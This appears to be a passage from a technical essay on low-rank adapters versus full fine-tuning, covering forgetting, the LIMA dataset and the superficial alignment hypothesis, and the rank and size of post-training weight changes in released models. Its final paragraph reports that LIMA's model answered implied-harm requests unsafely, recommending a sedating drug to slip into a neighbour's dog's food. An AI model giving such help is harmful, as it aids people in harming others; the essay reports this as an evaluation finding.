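The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar strong directions it calls intruder dimensions. Each task added more of them to the adapter models, while full fine-tuning added almost none. The number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and durations, and 0.59 for the Llama-2-7B models. At high learning rates, adapters with many intruder dimensions forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model even after a single task.

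Experiments that shrank intruder dimensions suggest that they contribute to forgetting. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics instructions, shrinking the strongest intruder dimension of each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%, though the same change lowered a rank-16 adapter's accuracy by 15%. When the researchers shrank a neighbouring pretrained direction in RoBERTa instead, forgetting increased. Full fine-tuning forgot the most on code despite having hardly any intruder dimensions among its strongest directions, so they can't explain its forgetting.

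Training only a few parameters does not guarantee that a model keeps its performance either. When Anantha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a few hundred short programming problems, an adapter with only 16 trainable parameters reduced its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 63.4%. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 57.9%, while the merged adapters, with a total rank of 40, raised it to 80.4%. HumanEval is close to the training task, so it tests generalisation more than forgetting, but the lowest rank did not protect the model best.

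Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards and τ is the set of prompts for the new task. The first test trained a small image network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothing. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and reinforcement learning alike, while measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%.

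In the image network, they could also choose training labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence. The network forgot even less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the answers a model learns matter more than the training method. Reinforcement learning usually has an advantage because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give.

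This study does not rule out every role for rank. All its training methods produced full-rank weight changes, so rank in the strict sense could not have predicted differences between them, and the published comparison does not include it. Shenfeld and colleagues do not report energy or stable rank, which could have differed between the methods. Rank might also matter indirectly, if a low-rank adapter limits how far the outputs can move.

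The HumanEval results are weak evidence of such an indirect effect. Biderman and colleagues generated 50 programs for each problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning reduced the variety most, and the adapters reduced it less. An adapter that preserves more of the original model's variety has probably changed its outputs less, but the number of distinct programs is a crude substitute for the divergence, which they did not measure.

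## What does this imply for large post-training runs compared with small sets such as LIMA?

Post-training sets range from about a thousand examples to more than a million. A small set needs only a very low-rank adapter, while a set with billions of tokens of reasoning could exceed the capacity of any adapter in common use. Full fine-tuning can still produce a high-rank weight change, even on a small set. In released models, the SFT stage mostly determines the rank of the total change, and preference training and RL barely affect it.

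### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known small set is LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on its 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, using ordinary SFT without preference training or RL. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote or adapted the other 250. The set contains about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them in 200 wikiHow articles.

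Human raters then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These systems date from April 2023, and current models are far stronger. The comparison with a model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples is still informative because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, even though the other model was trained on 52 times as many examples.

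Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The hypothesis is about what a model learns and doesn't predict the rank of the weight change.

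The LIMA paper also tested the effect of quantity on a seven-billion-parameter model, using ChatGPT to grade how helpful the model's answers were. Training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. The extra examples all came from one source and the test measured general helpfulness, so this result does not rule out teaching mathematics or programming with more data.

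The small set also left gaps in the model's abilities. In ten test conversations with several turns, 45% of its replies were excellent, and adding just 30 example dialogues raised this to 76%. That fits the hypothesis, since 30 dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch. The model was also not reliably safe after training on 13 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

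### The rank needed to store each set

The rule for converting tokens to rank gives the adapter rank needed to memorise a whole training set. The table applies it to an eight-billion-parameter model, assuming 1 bit per token and 2.0 to 3.4 bits stored per adapter parameter. It includes the 10,000 Alpaca examples that Altaf used. The Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 sizes are the approximate ones given earlier.

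| Training set | Examples | Tokens | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 0.75 million | 1 |
| Altaf's Alpaca sample | 10,000 | 1.8 million | 1 |
| Tülu 3, SFT data | about 1 million | 500 million | 54–92 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 1,100–1,800 |

LIMA would take up only 8–14% of a rank-1 adapter's capacity. Even if its text were completely random, at 17 bits per token, a rank of 2 or 3 would be enough. Tülu 3 would need a rank at or above the top of the usual range of 8 to 64, but a rank-256 adapter could hold it.

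Memorising OpenThoughts 3 would take an adapter with 3 to 5 billion parameters, which defeats the purpose of using one. But a model can learn from reasoning examples without memorising them. The estimate also scales with the number of bits per token, which may be below 1 because long reasoning answers are repetitive and follow standard steps.

Preference data contain much less information than their token count suggests. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B used 378,301 pairs of answers, according to the recipe that Shiromani reproduced. Each label marks which answer is better, so the labels contain at most 378,301 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all layers of this model has about 750,000 parameters and could hold around 1.5 million bits. DPO also trains on the text of the answers, and the weights may store some of that text too.

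The rule does not measure how good the answers are. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's answers improved during training even as its predictions of held-out text got worse, so they chose the final model by judging answers to 50 development prompts.

### How far each stage moves the weights

In Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, SFT moved the weights far more than the later stages did. Shiromani measured each stage against the one before it:

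| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 16.2% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| Think, trained for long reasoning | 15.0% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

In Tülu 3 8B, DPO and RL moved the weights by 0.08% and 0.07%. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between stages. In one of Shiromani's own SFT runs, 4,800 examples moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 3.7%, about 40 times as far as the 378,301 preference pairs moved those of OLMo 2 1B. At a hundredth of the learning rate, the same SFT moved the weights by 0.13%.

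A small weight change can still have a considerable effect on behaviour. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT change has about 34,000 times as much energy as the DPO change, but the DPO change has about 1,100 times as much leverage. The shift in the model's predictions is proportional to the product of energy and leverage, so DPO should shift them about a thirtieth as much as SFT does. The estimate is rough because it assumes that random changes affect the model equally before and after SFT, and because the underlying approximation is poor for a change as large as 16%.

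### Stable ranks of released models

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the stable rank of weight changes in twelve post-training pipelines that start from models in eight families. The table shows its SFT results, ordered by the size of the weight change. It gives stable rank as a number of directions, whereas the tables based on Altaf's work give it as a fraction of the maximum.

| Starting model | Purpose of SFT | Size of change | Stable rank of change | Stable rank of starting weights |
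|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics | 0.6% | 11 | 177 |
| Llama-3-8B | general | 1.9% | 64 | 154 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another run | mathematics | 2.4% | 60 | 177 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | mathematics | 3.0% | 64 | 179 |
| Mistral-7B | general | 3.8% | 20 | 181 |
| OLMo-2-7B | general | 7.3% | 156 | 141 |
| MiMo-7B | reasoning | 18.9% | 382 | 179 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | reasoning | 19.2% | 82 | 110 |
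| Olmo-3-7B | reasoning | 24.8% | 200 | 134 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 29.0% | 278 | 168 |

For Olmo 3, 24.8% is higher than Shiromani's 15.0%, probably because Qi and colleagues counted only the attention and MLP matrices.

The table leaves out one SFT run, on Qwen3-14B. This run and an RL run listed with the same starting model both show a change of just over 8%, in almost the same direction. Qwen's own post-training moved Qwen3-8B by 8.4%, so both changes probably include Qwen's post-training. An RL run on Qwen3-8B with a change of 8.1% looks suspicious for the same reason.

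Larger changes tend to have higher stable ranks, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten runs. In four of the five largest, the change has a higher stable rank than the weights it modifies. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has smaller matrices, and its stable rank of 82 is a larger share of the maximum than OLMo-2-7B's 156 (roughly 7% compared with 4%). In Altaf's small runs, the average change was always more concentrated than the pretrained weights. This pattern is the best sign in released models that heavier SFT uses more directions, but the runs differ in data, learning rate and duration, and any of these could be the cause.

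Weight decay probably doesn't explain most of the high ranks. It shrinks the pretrained matrix, which scales the matrix's existing directions without mixing them. Qi and colleagues measured how much of each weight change was this kind of rescaling. It made up at most 1% of the energy in eight of the ten runs, including MiMo and Olmo 3, but 15% in Qwen3-8B and 20% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The weight changes from DPO and RL, the stages after SFT, mostly had low stable ranks. In ten of the twelve stages the value was between 11 and 27, and the highest was 89. These stages barely affect the stable rank of the total weight change in the finished model. In Olmo 3 Think, that value is 200 both before and after DPO and RL, although the two stages raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 61.1% to 68.2%.

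### Training volume does not determine the order

The results from Altaf's thirteen pairs of released models are less regular. This table gives stable ranks as fractions of the maximum and includes the noise baseline for comparison.

| Weight change | Size of change | Stable rank | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 8.1% | 0.086 | 0.354 |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 0.039 | 0.356 |
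| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 0.075 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 0.124 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 |
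| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to Coder | 89% | 0.194 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to Coder | 92% | 0.191 | 0.432 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to Math | 156% | 0.200 | 0.432 |

Stable rank does not consistently increase with the amount of training in these models. The Coder and Math models are specialists trained on far more data than the instruct models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the specialists have a stable rank of about 0.2, compared with 0.051 for the instruct model. At half a billion parameters, the Coder model has a lower stable rank than the instruct model, 0.194 compared with 0.280, even though its weights moved eleven times as far. The three specialists have almost the same stable rank, although the Math model's weights moved much farther than those of the two Coder models.

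### Small sets and low-rank changes

LIMA fits in a rank-1 adapter, but Altaf's instruction-tuning runs suggest that full fine-tuning on it would not produce a change of very low rank. With only 10,000 examples, the 90% energy rank in those runs was about half the maximum, or about 485 directions on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The conversion rule gives a rank of about 1 for a data set of this size on an eight-billion-parameter model and only single digits on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so full fine-tuning used many more directions than it needed to store the data.

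LIMA has a tenth as many examples as Altaf's Qwen run, but the model saw each one more often. Zhou and colleagues chose their final checkpoint between the fifth and tenth pass, after the model had read 4 to 8 million tokens, compared with about 5 million in the Qwen run. Training on LIMA took only 160 to 310 optimiser steps, compared with 1,840, but a shorter run need not lower the energy rank much, because Altaf's code run reached the same energy rank as the instruction run in 680 steps. It is therefore quite possible that full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model on LIMA gives an energy rank in the thousands, though this extrapolates from much smaller models trained with a different learning rate.

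Stable rank gives the original expectation more support. Two of Altaf's released instruct models start from the same weights as the 10,000-example runs but went through much larger and more varied post-training. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, stable rank is 0.280 for the released model and 0.097 for the small run, and on SmolLM2-360M it is 0.039 and 0.025. The rank $R_a$ of order $a = 2$, which gives less weight to the single strongest direction, shows the same pattern, with 0.66 compared with 0.38 on Qwen and 0.24 compared with 0.15 on SmolLM2.

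In these two cases, the larger post-training run spread its energy more evenly. Altaf has no explanation for the released Qwen model's unusually high value, and the runs differed in training method as well as amount of data, so we can't estimate a rate of growth from this comparison.

### Do unchanged singular values mean a superficial change?

Wu and co-authors (2025) looked for evidence of the superficial alignment hypothesis in model weights. According to Altaf, they compared the entropy effective rank of whole weight matrices, computed from singular values, before and after post-training. It stayed at about 85% of the maximum, which they took as a sign that post-training is superficial.

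Altaf reproduced the measurement and compared it with the effect of the random change described earlier, which cut Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to about 4%. Post-training had changed the effective rank of the model's weight matrices by 0.13%, and the random change by only 0.5%. In all seven pairs of base and instruct models, neither change moved it by more than 0.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether a model has learned something superficial, learned something deep or been severely damaged.

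The reason is partly mathematical. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW cannot shift any singular value of the weight matrix by more than the largest singular value of ΔW:

$$|\sigma_i(W_0 + \Delta W) - \sigma_i(W_0)| \le \sigma_1(\Delta W).$$

Since the largest singular value of a matrix is its size divided by the square root of its stable rank, the limit can be compared with the strongest pretrained direction:

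$$\frac{\sigma_1(\Delta W)}{\sigma_1(W_0)} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{sr}(W_0)}{\operatorname{sr}(\Delta W)}},$$

where ρ is the relative displacement. For a given displacement, a higher stable rank lowers the limit. In Olmo 3 Think, with a displacement of 24.8% and stable ranks of 134 and 200, it is about 20%. The actual shifts were smaller still. Qi and colleagues report that the largest shift in a matrix averaged 5% of its strongest singular value. Singular values that barely move are therefore no evidence of a low-rank change, and a high-rank one can make them even more stable.

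Wu and co-authors also proposed an edit based on the effective rank of ΔW, which keeps the strong directions and shrinks the rest to a fifth of their size. Altaf tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, where it changed GSM8K accuracy by 0.0 points (95% interval −0.8 to +0.8). Wu and co-authors had reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points (−2.1 to +4.0) with somewhat different test settings, so a small gain remains possible. Because the effective rank is close to its noise baseline, the edit treats most directions as strong and affects only about 1% of the energy.

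Qi and colleagues tested whether models need their singular values to change at all. They wrote each weight change in terms of the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix, $W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^{\top}$:

$$P = U_0^{\top}\, \Delta W\, V_0 .$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing connections between input and output directions. The other entries connect input directions to different output directions. When the matrix is not square, part of ΔW can also lie outside these directions. Removing the diagonal part left 24 of 25 models within 4.3 points of their full score on the five mathematics tests.

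That result shows less than it seems to, because the diagonal part usually held so little energy that removing a random part of the same size made no clear difference either. Only two models had enough energy in the diagonal part for a proper test. In the reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing an equally large random part lowered it by 15.2. In the model based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 20.3 points, and the model often kept revising its reasoning without reaching an answer. Rescaling existing directions therefore mattered much more in the second model than in the first.

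### Reasoning and knowledge compared with alignment

Large SFT sets contain mathematics, code and long reasoning as well as examples of how to respond to users, so a high rank need not come from alignment. In the ten SFT runs above, the reasoning runs moved the weights farthest and mostly had the highest stable ranks. Altaf's controls are also evidence against a special role for alignment, because the stable rank for instruction data did not stand out from those for code and Wikipedia, and real preferences gave about the same rank as half-swapped ones.

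The reasoning gains don't seem to require all that movement. MiMo-7B's developers trained the same base model both by SFT and directly by RL. The base model averaged 9.6% on the mathematics tests. SFT raised this to 65.6%, with a displacement of 18.9% and a stable rank of 382. RL raised it to 49.7%, with a displacement of 0.2% and a stable rank of 28. RL achieved 72% of SFT's gain while moving the weights about a hundredth as far.

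On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an RL run that moved the weights by 0.1% raised the average score on mathematics tests from 35.8% to 50.1%, while one SFT run moved them by 2.4% and left the average at 35.0%. The other changes from SFT may include knowledge and skills that these tests don't cover, the style of the training answers, and noise.

These results can support the superficial alignment hypothesis in a broad sense. If a tiny weight change is enough to bring out mathematical reasoning, the model probably acquired much of that ability in pretraining. But a small weight change does not prove that the model learned little, since in an eight-billion-parameter model it can still hold a lot of information. The base model may also have failed some problems only because its answers had the wrong format.

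Data quantity matters more for reasoning than LIMA's plateau suggests. Altaf cites a study by Raghavendra and co-authors (2024) in which reasoning kept improving with more post-training data. The adapter experiments on the Tülu-v2 mixture are consistent with this, since rank 16 was enough for conversation but scored lower than rank 256 and full fine-tuning on mathematics. The superficial alignment hypothesis could therefore be roughly right about conversational style but wrong about other parts of post-training.

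### What follows for aligning with adapters

A low-rank adapter should have ample capacity for a small set that teaches tone, format or how to address the user. A rank of 8 or 16 may still be worth using if it speeds up training, but LIMA's size is no reason to go higher. For a mixture of a million examples that includes code and mathematics, the estimates suggest a rank in the dozens or hundreds, and full fine-tuning is the safer choice for billions of tokens of new material.

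A pipeline could also use full fine-tuning for the large SFT stage and adapters for preference training and RL. Adapters seem reasonable for those stages because rewards and preference labels contain little information, and adapters have matched full fine-tuning in RL. Training the adapter directly is probably better than compressing the weight change from a finished DPO run, because Altaf's runs with swapped labels suggest that the strongest directions of that change may not encode the preferences.

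A higher rank can't make up for situations missing from the training data. LIMA's model still gave unsafe answers after full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit the rank of the weight change. It sometimes refused openly harmful requests, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the harmful intent was only implied. For example, when asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a sedating drug.
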